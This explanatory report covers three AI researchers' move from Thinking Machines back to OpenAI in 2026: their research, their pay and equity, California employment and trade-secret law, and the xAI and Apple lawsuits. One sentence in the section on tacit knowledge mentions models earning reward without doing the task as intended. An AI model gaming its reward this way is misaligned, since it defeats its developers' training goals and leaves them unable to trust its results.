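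Radford, Metz and Chintala found a set of design rules that made generative adversarial networks work much more reliably. They removed the fully connected hidden layers, let the networks learn how to shrink and enlarge images instead of using fixed formulas, and normalised the signals between layers to keep them in a sensible range. After training on about three million bedroom photographs, the generator produced plausible new ones at 64 by 64 pixels. To test whether the discriminator had learned anything general, they used its internal features to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, which it had not seen in training, and got 82.8% right.

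They also found that they could combine features of pictures by adding and subtracting the generator's random inputs. Taking the average input for a smiling woman, subtracting the average for a woman with a neutral expression, and adding the average for a man with a neutral expression produced pictures of a smiling man. DCGAN was the usual starting point for making images for several years, but newer methods have long since replaced it.

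Metz spent years working on learned optimisers at Google Brain. The bibliography dblp lists several of his papers from 2022 and 2023 on them and closely related methods. People design ordinary optimisers by hand. Adam, the most widely used, follows a short formula, and someone has to choose a good learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. A learned optimiser is a small neural network that takes in the error signals and outputs the changes to make to the model being trained.

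The largest of these was VeLO, which Metz and ten colleagues released in November 2022. They had it train many small networks on different tasks, measured how well each one performed, and adjusted VeLO to improve the results. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or more than 300 years on one of Google's AI chips. VeLO needed no tuning on a benchmark of 83 tasks, and on about half of them it was more than four times faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

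VeLO did not replace Adam. Metz and his colleagues found that it performed poorly on models much larger, and runs much longer, than those it was trained on, which are the cases that matter most to a frontier lab. In 2023 Fady Rezk and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere tested VeLO independently and found that it was not reliably faster or better than its competitors, and that one of its settings did need tuning. VeLO is probably better evidence of Metz's skill at running a very large and delicate training project than of a lasting advance in optimisation.

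### Schoenholz's research

Schoenholz trained as a physicist and applied statistical physics to neural networks at Google. *Deep Information Propagation*, a 2016 paper he wrote with Justin Gilmer, Surya Ganguli and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, is about how deep a network can be before it becomes impossible to train.

They considered a network before training, when its weights are still random, and followed two different inputs through it. If the weights are small, the two signals become more alike at every layer, until the network gives the same output for every input. If the weights are large, the signals from two almost identical inputs end up unrelated. In either case, the later layers receive no useful information about the input, so the network can't be trained.

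A single number, χ, describes this. It is the factor by which a small difference between two inputs grows or shrinks at each layer. When χ is below 1, differences fade over a typical depth of

ξ = −1 / ln χ

layers. With χ at 0.9, ξ is about 9.5 layers, and with χ at 0.99 it is about 100. At exactly 1, the border between order and chaos, ξ becomes infinite and information can in principle travel through any number of layers. Schoenholz and his co-authors trained networks of many depths and found that training succeeded where the theory predicted, up to a few times ξ. In 2018 he and other colleagues used the same approach to train a plain image-recognition network with 10,000 layers.

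The results apply most directly to simple, very wide networks, and modern language models are more complicated. But an optimisation lead needs the habit of predicting which settings will still work at a larger size without paying to test them.

His most widely reported work was in another field. dblp's *Samuel S. Schoenholz* page lists him as the third of six authors on "Scaling deep learning for materials discovery", which *Nature* published in 2023. The project, GNoME, looked for new stable crystals, meaning ones that cannot lower their energy by breaking up into other known materials.

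GNoME generated candidate crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known ones, and used a neural network to predict their energies. The team checked the most promising with density functional theory, a slow but much more accurate quantum physics calculation, then retrained the network on the results and repeated the process. By the end, more than 80% of the structures the network picked passed the check. The team reported 381,000 new stable materials, compared with about 48,000 known before, and noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

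Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials. Their criticism of the chemistry does not cast doubt on the machine learning, because the network did become very good at predicting the results of the compute-intensive calculation.

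### What could a rival not learn from their papers?

The three had known each other's work since well before OpenAI. Zoph and Schoenholz co-authored a 2017 Google Brain paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Metz and Schoenholz co-authored a 2021 paper on when gradients, the error signals that guide training, stop being useful. GNoME's lead author, Amil Merchant, also worked on VeLO. Most of their research was about the training process: which architecture to use, how to update the weights, and how to set up a deep network so that it learns at all.

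Any competitor can read those papers, and most of the ideas in them are now standard or out of date. But OpenAI did not publish the methods behind its work from late 2022 onwards. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* names hundreds of contributors but withholds the model's size, data and training details, citing competition as well as safety. Thinking Machines Lab complained at its launch that this kind of knowledge was concentrated, and its own founders were among the people who had it.

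Some of that knowledge is factual, such as which mixture of data worked, and a company may be able to protect it as a trade secret. Much of it is harder to write down. Someone who has taken several models from a raw state to release has seen many ideas fail, and companies rarely publish those failures. That person can also recognise early when a training run is going wrong or when the model is earning reward without doing the task as intended. Zoph had also built and managed a large team under the pressure of regular ChatGPT releases, which very few people had done by 2024.

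By January 2026 Zoph and Metz had been away from OpenAI for more than a year. In that time, reinforcement learning for reasoning had grown from a new technique into a central part of the work. Their knowledge of OpenAI's particular recipes was out of date, but OpenAI already had the newer ones. Their judgement about training runs, and Zoph's experience of managing the people who carry them out, would have remained much more useful.

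## Why did OpenAI want them back, and why might they have returned?

The best-supported reasons for the move are OpenAI's pay and, at least for Zoph, a bad relationship with Murati. The three men have said very little about why they moved. Metz has never publicly explained why he left Thinking Machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*, and Zoph's comments to the Journal were about his dismissal. Most explanations come from journalists and unnamed people close to the companies.

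Three of these explanations come from one unnamed former OpenAI researcher, who was in contact with Thinking Machines employees and spoke to Kahn and Goldman. The researcher thought the departures were mostly about money, that unclear product plans had frustrated some of the staff, and that Simo saw a chance to damage the startup's fundraising. This account is second-hand, and none of the remarks Kahn and Goldman quote is specifically about Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz.

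### Did OpenAI offer them more money?

The former researcher said the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. Kahn and Goldman add that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly offer cash pay that is often more than a million dollars a year, which young AI companies can't afford to give many employees.

A shortage of cash probably mattered more for ordinary researchers than for these three. Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion, so it could have paid each of its most senior people a few million dollars a year.

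OpenAI had a clearer advantage in stock. Its stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across about 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). OpenAI spent about 46% of its revenue on this pay. By comparison, Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about $250,000, adjusted for inflation.

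Senior researchers probably receive much more than the average. Tim Tully, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that research scientists at a well-established startup can get grants of $2 million to $4 million. OpenAI also gave one-time bonuses to some research and engineering staff in August 2025, and CTech, citing the Journal, reports that some of these bonuses were several million dollars.

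No news outlet appears to have reported what OpenAI offered Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz, and The Next Web states that nobody has reported Metz's pay there. The nearest comparison is the $1.5 billion over six years that Meta reportedly offered Tulloch, which Meta disputed. The Next Web (2026) also reports that Zuckerberg had offered roughly $1 billion for all of Thinking Machines. It would be odd for Meta to value one engineer above the entire company, so at least one of these figures is probably misleading.

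There is some evidence that money was not their only reason for returning. Palazzolo reports in *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati* that Meta offered several Thinking Machines researchers large pay packages in the summer of 2025, and all of them declined. It is unclear whether Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz were among those researchers, but the refusals suggest that money alone was not enough to draw people away from Thinking Machines.

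Zoph and Metz also had a lot to lose as co-founders. Their actual stakes and vesting terms are private, but suppose a founder owned 2% of Thinking Machines, vesting over four years, and left after one year. At the $12 billion valuation, the founder would give up $180 million of a stake worth $240 million on paper. At the $50 billion valuation that the company was discussing with investors, the loss would be $750 million.

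Someone who gave up such a stake for financial reasons must have had a very large offer or doubted that the shares would ever be worth that much. Doubt would have been reasonable, because Thinking Machines had one product and little revenue. Kahn and Goldman also say that researchers may see a young company's stock as riskier than OpenAI's.

### How much difference did OpenAI's vesting terms make?

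OpenAI had dropped its vesting cliff about a month before it hired the three. Another invented example shows the effect on a senior recruit. A researcher joins with a $20 million grant that vests in equal parts over 48 months, or about $417,000 a month. The table gives the value of the shares the researcher keeps when they leave, if the share price stays the same.

| Leaves after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
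|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $0 | $0 | $2.1 million |
| 7 months | $0 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| 12 months | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Zoph stayed at OpenAI for roughly five months this time, and Metz for roughly seven. On these invented terms, a person who left when Zoph did would have gained from the December 2025 change. The cut to six months in April 2025 would already have been enough for a person who stayed as long as Metz. OpenAI may have given the two men different terms altogether, since senior recruits often negotiate their own.

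Vesting terms matter little to someone who expects to stay for years, so they were probably a minor reason to join. They may have mattered more to Zoph, because Thinking Machines had just dismissed him amid allegations about his conduct. Under a 12-month cliff, he would have risked getting no equity if OpenAI had changed its mind about him in his first year.

### Could they sell OpenAI shares sooner?

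Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no public market for them. Kahn and Goldman suggest that this also made OpenAI more attractive. In January 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about going public within a year or two, which would let employees sell their shares much earlier than they probably could at Thinking Machines.

OpenAI had also arranged several private share sales for its staff. In late 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investment company SoftBank at $210 each (Goldman, 2024). A much larger sale followed in October 2025, when more than 600 people sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of up to $11 million each. OpenAI had raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and about 75 people sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75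 multimillionaires*.

In another sale in 2026, after the three returned, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Two former employees told Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, that many people made around $10 million, including some outside leadership.

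These sales were probably less useful to a newly rehired employee than one might expect from the totals. The Decoder reports that sellers in October 2025 had to have held their shares for at least two years. If OpenAI kept that rule, the three could not have sold shares from a January 2026 grant until January 2028 at the earliest. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) instead describes the requirement as two years of employment at the company. Under that rule, Zoph's earlier time at OpenAI might have counted and let him sell new shares sooner. The Decoder's version seems more likely, because Goldman reports that sellers in the 2024 sale had to hold their stock for two years.

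Former employees could also take part in the 2024 and 2025 share sales, so Zoph and Metz did not need to return to OpenAI to sell any shares they still owned from their first period there.

The better attraction of their new shares was the prospect of a stock market listing, although nobody at OpenAI could have promised the three a date in January. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Later that month The New York Times reported that the company was considering a delay, according to CTech.

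### Did they need more computing power?

Kahn and Goldman suggest that access to chips was another significant factor. The established companies buy so many that Nvidia, the main supplier, gives them priority, and Google makes its own. A startup may struggle to get enough even though it needs fewer.

This is the journalists' own reasoning. They do not say how many chips Thinking Machines had or quote anyone who left because of a shortage. They also point out that a startup with few customers can use most of its chips for research, while OpenAI has to divide its chips between research, training new models and running ChatGPT. This is an advantage for researchers, who care more about the computing power available for their project than about the company's total.

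Nvidia had invested in Thinking Machines, which may have helped it get chips. Still, $2 billion is not much for a company that wants to train frontier models, and large-scale reinforcement learning, which Metz knew well, uses a lot of computing power. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, written when Zoph left OpenAI again, lists computing power among the things top researchers consider when they choose an employer, along with money, each company's chances of leading the field, and whether they trust its leaders to use their power responsibly.

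So computing power is a plausible reason for Metz and Schoenholz to return, though there is no direct evidence for it. It is a less plausible reason for Zoph, who went on to run enterprise sales at OpenAI.

### Were they unhappy with the product plans?

The former researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people inside Thinking Machines had been frustrated by unclear product direction. But the researcher also said these issues "have been resolved more recently", and Kahn and Goldman conclude that it is unclear how much the issues contributed.

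The Decoder reported that week that Thinking Machines planned to release a consumer voice assistant and its own models later in 2026. This fits the claim that the company had settled the question, at least in outline.

But Infinity Compliance's account of the January meeting describes Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz as deeply unhappy with the company's direction by then. Both accounts could be right, because a company can settle an argument about its products by choosing a plan that some of those involved dislike. The three may also have objected less to the plan than to who was making the decisions, since they asked Murati to give Zoph more power.

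### Why did they report to Simo instead of the head of research?

The three are known for training models, so Mark Chen, the head of research, would have been a more obvious manager for them than Simo. Kahn and Goldman offer two explanations. The three may have wanted to build products and do more applied research than they could at Thinking Machines, or Simo may have seized a chance to disrupt the startup's fundraising.

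A simpler possibility is that Simo arranged the hiring and put the recruits in her own organisation. Post-training is close to product work because it determines how a model such as ChatGPT behaves with users. Zoph had led post-training at OpenAI for two years, so moving to Simo's organisation was a smaller change for him than for a researcher who had only written papers.

The evidence that they wanted product jobs is mixed. Contrary Research cites a former OpenAI employee who complained of researchers "being forced to do product" and said this was one reason Murati's startup first appealed to people. Nothing shows that Zoph or Metz shared the complaint, but if they left OpenAI in 2024 because of it, returning to the product side would be strange.

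Zoph's next move, a return to research, counts somewhat against the idea. In August 2026, after leaving OpenAI, he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind to work on reinforcement learning and post-training (Sina, *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了*, 2026). He may have wanted a business role in January and changed his mind after trying one, or he may have accepted it because it was the job on offer.

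The motives of Metz and Schoenholz are harder to infer. Metz had worked under Zoph at OpenAI, and both had worked with him at Thinking Machines. They may have cared more about keeping Zoph as their manager than about which executive he reported to.

### Had the relationship with Murati broken down?

For Zoph, this explanation has the most detailed evidence, including his reduced role and the argument in January. According to The Independent, the Journal's sources also said that Zoph had at first denied a relationship with a colleague that both of them later confirmed. If so, Murati had a reason to trust him less from the summer of 2025.

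Zoph had less power than his title suggested and little prospect of getting more, whether or not Murati was right about his performance. Many people in that position would look for another job.

This also fits the timing better than some other explanations. OpenAI's pay had been high for a long time, and Thinking Machines had always had fewer chips, but the relationship seems to have got worse in the six months before Zoph left. Simo said that OpenAI had been working on the move for several weeks before Monday's meeting, so the meeting can't have started it, but it may have ended his last hope of a better role at Thinking Machines.

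There is less evidence about why Metz and Schoenholz returned. Loyalty to Zoph would explain why they resigned the day Murati fired him, and perhaps why they went to the same employer. But if OpenAI had been negotiating with all three since December, Metz and Schoenholz had probably been thinking of leaving before she fired him.

A quarrel with Murati explains why someone would leave Thinking Machines, but not why he would choose OpenAI over Google, Meta or Anthropic. OpenAI was in some ways the easiest choice for the three, because they knew its staff and how it worked, and its managers knew what they could do.

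### What did OpenAI need them for?

The Information called the hires a win for OpenAI after months of heavy competition from Google, Anthropic and others. OpenAI had also lost several researchers to Meta in 2025. Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had helped to build ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they would have been valuable even without a specific vacancy.

According to Axios, the most sought-after researchers can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments and can attract other scientists. One or two important hires can lead to more, and a prominent departure can prompt others to leave. That fits what happened at Thinking Machines, where at least one more researcher followed the three to OpenAI within days.

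OpenAI may also have needed leaders for its business. Forlini describes Zoph as head of enterprise sales (sales to companies and other large organisations). *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web that draws on The Verge, links the role to OpenAI's plan to drop its "side quests" and focus on business customers and programming before going public.

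The job is unusual for a machine learning researcher, but it makes some sense. Companies that buy AI systems usually want them to do particular tasks with the company's own documents and software, and adapting a model to do this is partly a post-training problem. Zoph had also just spent a year at a startup whose only product helped customers adapt models.

Simo had not settled the details of the three men's roles when she announced their return, so she may have chosen Zoph for the sales job only later. A need for business leaders also barely explains why she wanted Metz and Schoenholz, who specialized in training models. OpenAI more likely wanted them because of its general need for experienced researchers.

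### Did Simo want to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising?

The claim that Simo wanted to hurt Thinking Machines comes from a former OpenAI researcher cited by Kahn and Goldman. They describe it as a suggestion and report no document or witness to her decision. The researcher was in touch with people at Thinking Machines, who had reason to be angry with Simo.

The timing makes the idea worth considering, because Thinking Machines was raising money. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the departures had made investors uneasy. It also noted that Murati left OpenAI during an important fundraising period in 2024 and took 20 colleagues with her.

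But any competitor that hired two co-founders at once would have harmed Thinking Machines, so the harm does not show what Simo intended. OpenAI had good reasons to hire these people whether or not the startup was raising money, and Zoph was unhappy enough to be looking to leave. Meta also recruited from Thinking Machines, and had an obvious reason to after Murati refused to sell the company.

Simo's public announcement, an hour after Murati's, made the loss more visible. It also served OpenAI's ordinary interests by showing that the company could attract well-known researchers and letting it respond to the leak about Zoph's conduct. Simo must have known the news would hurt Murati and may have been glad of it, but there is little reason to think this was why she hired the three researchers.

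## Why could OpenAI hire a rival's founders without delay?

California law let Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz join OpenAI on the day they left Thinking Machines. Both companies are based in San Francisco, and California voids non-competes, which are contract terms that bar departing employees from working for a rival. Employees there can also generally quit without notice. The law does restrict what employees may do for a future employer before they leave, and what confidential information they may take with them.

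### Non-competes in California

The rule dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code. It voids any contract to the extent that the contract restrains someone from engaging in "a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind" (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024).

For years, some federal courts in California enforced restrictions that they considered narrow enough. The California Supreme Court ended this in August 2008 with *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, which held that those courts had misread section 16600 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements*, 2008). Edwards was an accountant whose contract barred him from soliciting certain clients of the firm for twelve months after he left. Since January 2024, section 16600 itself has required courts to follow *Edwards* and void employment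 non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored".

Section 16600.5, which took effect at the same time, makes void contracts unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed them. An employer that signs or tries to enforce one breaks the law, and the worker can sue for damages and recover legal fees. According to the bill's findings (LegiScan, *Contracts in restraint of trade*, 2023), California employers were still having staff sign clearly void clauses. A year later the law firm Fisher Phillips wrote that employers outside California were unsure how far the new section reached, but that uncertainty hardly matters here because both companies are in the same city.

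The main exception covers people who sell a business. If Murati had accepted Meta's offer for Thinking Machines, Meta could have asked the founders to sign non-competes when they sold their shares. An employer can't use the exception merely by giving an employee stock. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a California appeals court threw out a non-compete that a clinic had tried to justify by making a doctor buy 9% of its shares.

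A California employer also usually can't penalize people for joining a competitor by taking away what they have already earned. Vesting is lawful because it depends on how long people stay, not on where they go next. That makes it one of the few ways a California startup can keep its founders, and OpenAI could weaken that incentive by offering its own stock.

### Loyalty to a current employer

Employees owe their employer loyalty while they work there, so they may not secretly work for a competitor or use the employer's confidential information to help one. They may still look for another job, interview with a competitor and accept an offer before they resign.

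Company officers have a stricter duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act in the company's interests. The leading California case is *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966). Glen, the president of a legal publisher, was planning to join a rival. While still in office, he helped the rival recruit the publisher's staff, gave it confidential details of their pay, and misled his own company about what was happening. The California Supreme Court held that he had broken his duty and that the rival was liable for taking part. It also said that officers may prepare to compete before they resign and do not always have to disclose their plans, but that whether they break their duty depends on what they do to prepare.

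As chief technology officer, Zoph probably owed this stricter duty until Murati fired him. Talking to OpenAI about a job for himself was most likely lawful, even if it gave Murati a reason to dismiss him. Recruiting Metz and Schoenholz for OpenAI while he was still an officer would have been much riskier legally.

### What counts as stealing a trade secret?

In California, information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. The definition in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act is similar. A researcher's general skill, such as the ability to spot a failing training run, does not qualify. To win, a company must identify the secret and show that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. Persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as improper.

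Some American courts will keep an employee from joining a competitor before the employee has disclosed any trade secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order keeping a PepsiCo manager out of a new job at Quaker for several months, because he could hardly help relying on PepsiCo's plans there. California courts reject this argument, which lawyers call inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock company tried to use it against a sales executive who had moved to a competitor. Tishler (2026), a trade-secret litigator, explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that the court refused because the argument would turn a promise of confidentiality into a non-compete that the employee had never agreed to. Tishler adds that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation under California law.

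The federal act has a similar safeguard. A judge can order someone not to use a secret but cannot stop that person from taking a job. The judge can attach conditions to the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

It is especially hard to prove that a trade secret was used in an AI model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, also by Tishler, contrasts this with the theft of a customer list, where the victim soon notices a competitor calling its customers. An outsider can't see whether a stolen training method improved a model, and even the model's developers may struggle to trace the effect.

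Courts sometimes infer from indirect evidence that a company used a rival's trade secrets. WeRide, a self-driving car company, sued a startup that its former chief executive had founded. The startup demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The startup also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. In 2019 a federal judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues.

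### xAI's case against OpenAI

The closest test of these rules is xAI's suit against OpenAI. According to Tishler, xAI said that eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, took source code and other confidential material. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) reports that xAI accused OpenAI of targeting people who knew xAI's code and its methods for launching data centres quickly.

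Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026, six weeks after OpenAI rehired Zoph. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her as writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had alleged that several of its former employees talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and downloaded files while negotiating their offers. But it had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, used them or made anyone's job depend on handing them over.

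Lin allowed xAI to revise its complaint. The new version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning and post-training and wanted to know how xAI had built its Grok 4 model. Lin dismissed this version too, on 15 June. She found that interviewers routinely ask candidates about earlier work, and that a contrary ruling could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

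In its separate suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, xAI had won an early order temporarily barring him from joining OpenAI. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. This weakened xAI's case because Li never worked at OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that he had used its secrets on the job.

Lin's second dismissal ended the case in her court, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported the notice of appeal on 13 July. Appeals there often take a year or more, so a ruling in 2026 would be unusually quick.

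### Apple's stronger case

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of encouraging recruits to share confidential information and advising them on how to avoid scrutiny when they left (Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *Apple files lawsuit accusing ChatGPT maker OpenAI of stealing trade secrets*). xAI's case lacked this kind of allegation. Apple also alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple designer who became OpenAI's chief hardware officer, told candidates to bring real Apple parts to their interviews. OpenAI said it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets".

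In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). OpenAI then volunteered not to use the disputed information while the case continues, as AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) reports. Later that month the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details of how it recruits, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

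The two cases do not conflict. xAI could describe only what its former employees did, while Apple also described what OpenAI's managers allegedly asked for. Hardware probably also helps Apple, because a part is easier to trace than an idea about training.

### Why can't the labs agree not to hire from each other?

Companies that can't stop their staff from joining rivals might want to agree with those rivals not to hire from each other. Because companies compete for workers as well as customers, antitrust law forbids such agreements unless they are a reasonable part of a genuine joint project. A lab may still decide on its own not to hire from another.

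In the 2000s, Apple, Google and other Silicon Valley companies agreed not to approach one another's employees. In 2007 Apple's Steve Jobs complained to Google's Eric Schmidt that a Google recruiter had contacted an Apple engineer, and Google fired the recruiter.

In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to recruit each other's employees, and the companies promised to end them. Employees then brought a class action accusing the companies of holding down pay between 2005 and 2009. Judge Lucy Koh rejected one proposed settlement of $324.5 million as too low. The final settlements came to $435 million for about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,800 each before legal fees. In 2016 the Justice Department warned that it would treat no-hire agreements as possible crimes if they weren't part of a legitimate collaboration between the employers.

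An agreement between OpenAI and Thinking Machines not to recruit each other's researchers would therefore have been riskier for both companies than the hiring itself.

### Non-competes at Google DeepMind in Britain

English courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than is reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, used non-competes of six months for some of its AI staff there and up to a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying them during that time and said it used such terms selectively. A year away is a long time for a researcher because the field's methods may change before it ends.

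A twelve-month restriction running from 14 January 2026 would have kept Zoph out of OpenAI until January 2027. He rejoined the company and left again well before then. Even in England, though, Murati might not have been able to enforce such a restriction. Under a 1909 ruling, *General Billposting v. Atkinson*, an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract generally can't enforce a non-compete against them. Murati would have wanted to show that she had good grounds for firing Zoph, or at least that she had given him the notice his contract required.

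### What could Thinking Machines have claimed?

Thinking Machines had several possible claims in January 2026, but each needed evidence that nobody has made public.

| Claim | Against | What Thinking Machines would have had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of loyalty | Zoph, or possibly the other two | He worked against the company while employed there, for example by recruiting colleagues for OpenAI |
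| Aiding that breach | OpenAI | It knew about the breach and substantially helped |
| Interference with employment | OpenAI | It did something independently unlawful to hire the three |
| Trade-secret misappropriation | Any of the three, or OpenAI | The defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used a specific secret |

The interference claim is weak on its own. In *Reeves v. Hanlon* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a company may hire away staff who are free to quit by making them a better offer, and is liable only if it also does something wrongful in itself, such as helping them steal files.

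The loyalty claim looks the most promising on the known facts. When Simo announced the hires, she already had Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph, so somebody had probably discussed the three as a team. The case would begin to resemble *Bancroft-Whitney* if Zoph, while he was chief technology officer, suggested the other two to OpenAI or persuaded them to leave, but not if OpenAI approached each man separately or the three only told one another that they were unhappy. Messages between Zoph and OpenAI from December and early January would be the most useful evidence.

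A trade-secret claim would need much more than the anonymous allegation that Zoph shared confidential information. Thinking Machines would have to identify the information and produce evidence such as download records or messages. Its unreleased models and fundraising plans might qualify as secrets, but the papers and code it had published would not. Proving that OpenAI used a training method would be even harder. The WeRide argument works against a newcomer that suddenly does something beyond its apparent abilities. OpenAI was already ahead of Thinking Machines and could plausibly say that it had developed almost any method itself.

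No lawsuit by Thinking Machines against OpenAI or the three men appears to have become public by early December 2026. The company may have thought they had done something wrong and still decided not to sue, because a lawsuit would have been slow and expensive and would have kept the departures in the news while Murati was raising money. OpenAI's lawyers could also have asked how she had recruited so many of OpenAI's own staff a year earlier. Thinking Machines still has time to bring a trade-secret claim, since the limit is generally three years from when the owner discovers the misuse or should have discovered it. Any dispute with the three men could have gone to private arbitration, which many American employment contracts require, and the public might never hear of it.

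## What happened to the three, and to Thinking Machines, afterwards?

Zoph and Metz left OpenAI again within eight months. Zoph ran its push to sell AI to businesses, left in June 2026 and joined Google DeepMind in August. Metz joined Meta the same week. No outlet appears to have reported that Schoenholz left. Thinking Machines lost more of its early staff but released its first model in July and was negotiating a $5 billion investment in November.

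### Zoph's job at OpenAI

According to Fortune (2026), Simo put Zoph in charge of selling OpenAI's products to businesses about a week after he returned, in a memo that The Information saw. The trade site Aigazine reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, stepped back from running the enterprise product and engineering work day to day. OpenAI also gave a separate leader to each of its biggest products, which were ChatGPT, the enterprise products, the coding tool Codex and advertising. The company wanted to turn research into products faster, which may be why it thought a researcher could do the job.

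Zoph took over a business that was losing market share. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023, more than a year before Anthropic had a comparable product. But the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40% of the market for language models in large organisations, up from 32% in July, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is coming for those sweet enterprise dollars in 2026*. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, so its figures should be treated with some caution. Çelebi (2026) reported in *Barret Zoph to lead OpenAI’s aggressive commercial pivot* that OpenAI's share had nearly halved since 2023.

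Part of the problem was OpenAI's branding, which had little to do with how well the models worked. Zoph's career had not prepared him to deal with it. The Information's podcast episode *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Enterprise War, OpenAI Ad Prices, Synthesia’s $4B Valuation* (January 2026) presented branding as OpenAI's biggest hurdle with business customers.

It is not publicly known what Zoph achieved. No outlet appears to have credited him with a particular contract, product or rise in sales. Five months was also a short time, since a large company can easily take that long to choose and approve new software. Zoph shared responsibility for sales with OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, and it is unclear how they divided the work. Even good sales figures for the first half of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that he did well.

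OpenAI's business side went through many other changes that year. Forlini reports that Srinivas Narayanan, the chief technology officer for business applications, announced in April that he was leaving. In August, after Zoph had gone, OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reported that it also lost two sales leaders to the software company Salesforce within a week.

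### Simo's illness and exit

Simo went on medical leave in April. Hinchliffe (2026) writes in *Fidji Simo steps back from OpenAI* that she has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic disorder of the nervous system, and had relapsed before she started at OpenAI. "It's now clear that I've pushed a little too far," she told staff when the leave began.

On 9 July Fidji Simo announced that she would become a part-time adviser instead of returning to her full-time role. She said her recovery would take much longer than she had expected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). OpenAI had by then changed her title from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI deployment, though some outlets still used the old title when reporting her exit. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most tasks.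 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI divided her product and business duties among its president, Greg Brockman, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon.

Simo was therefore away for roughly the last ten weeks of Zoph's time at OpenAI. She gave up her job about three weeks after Zoph left and six weeks before Metz left. No report connects her illness with either man's decision to leave.

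### Zoph's move to Google

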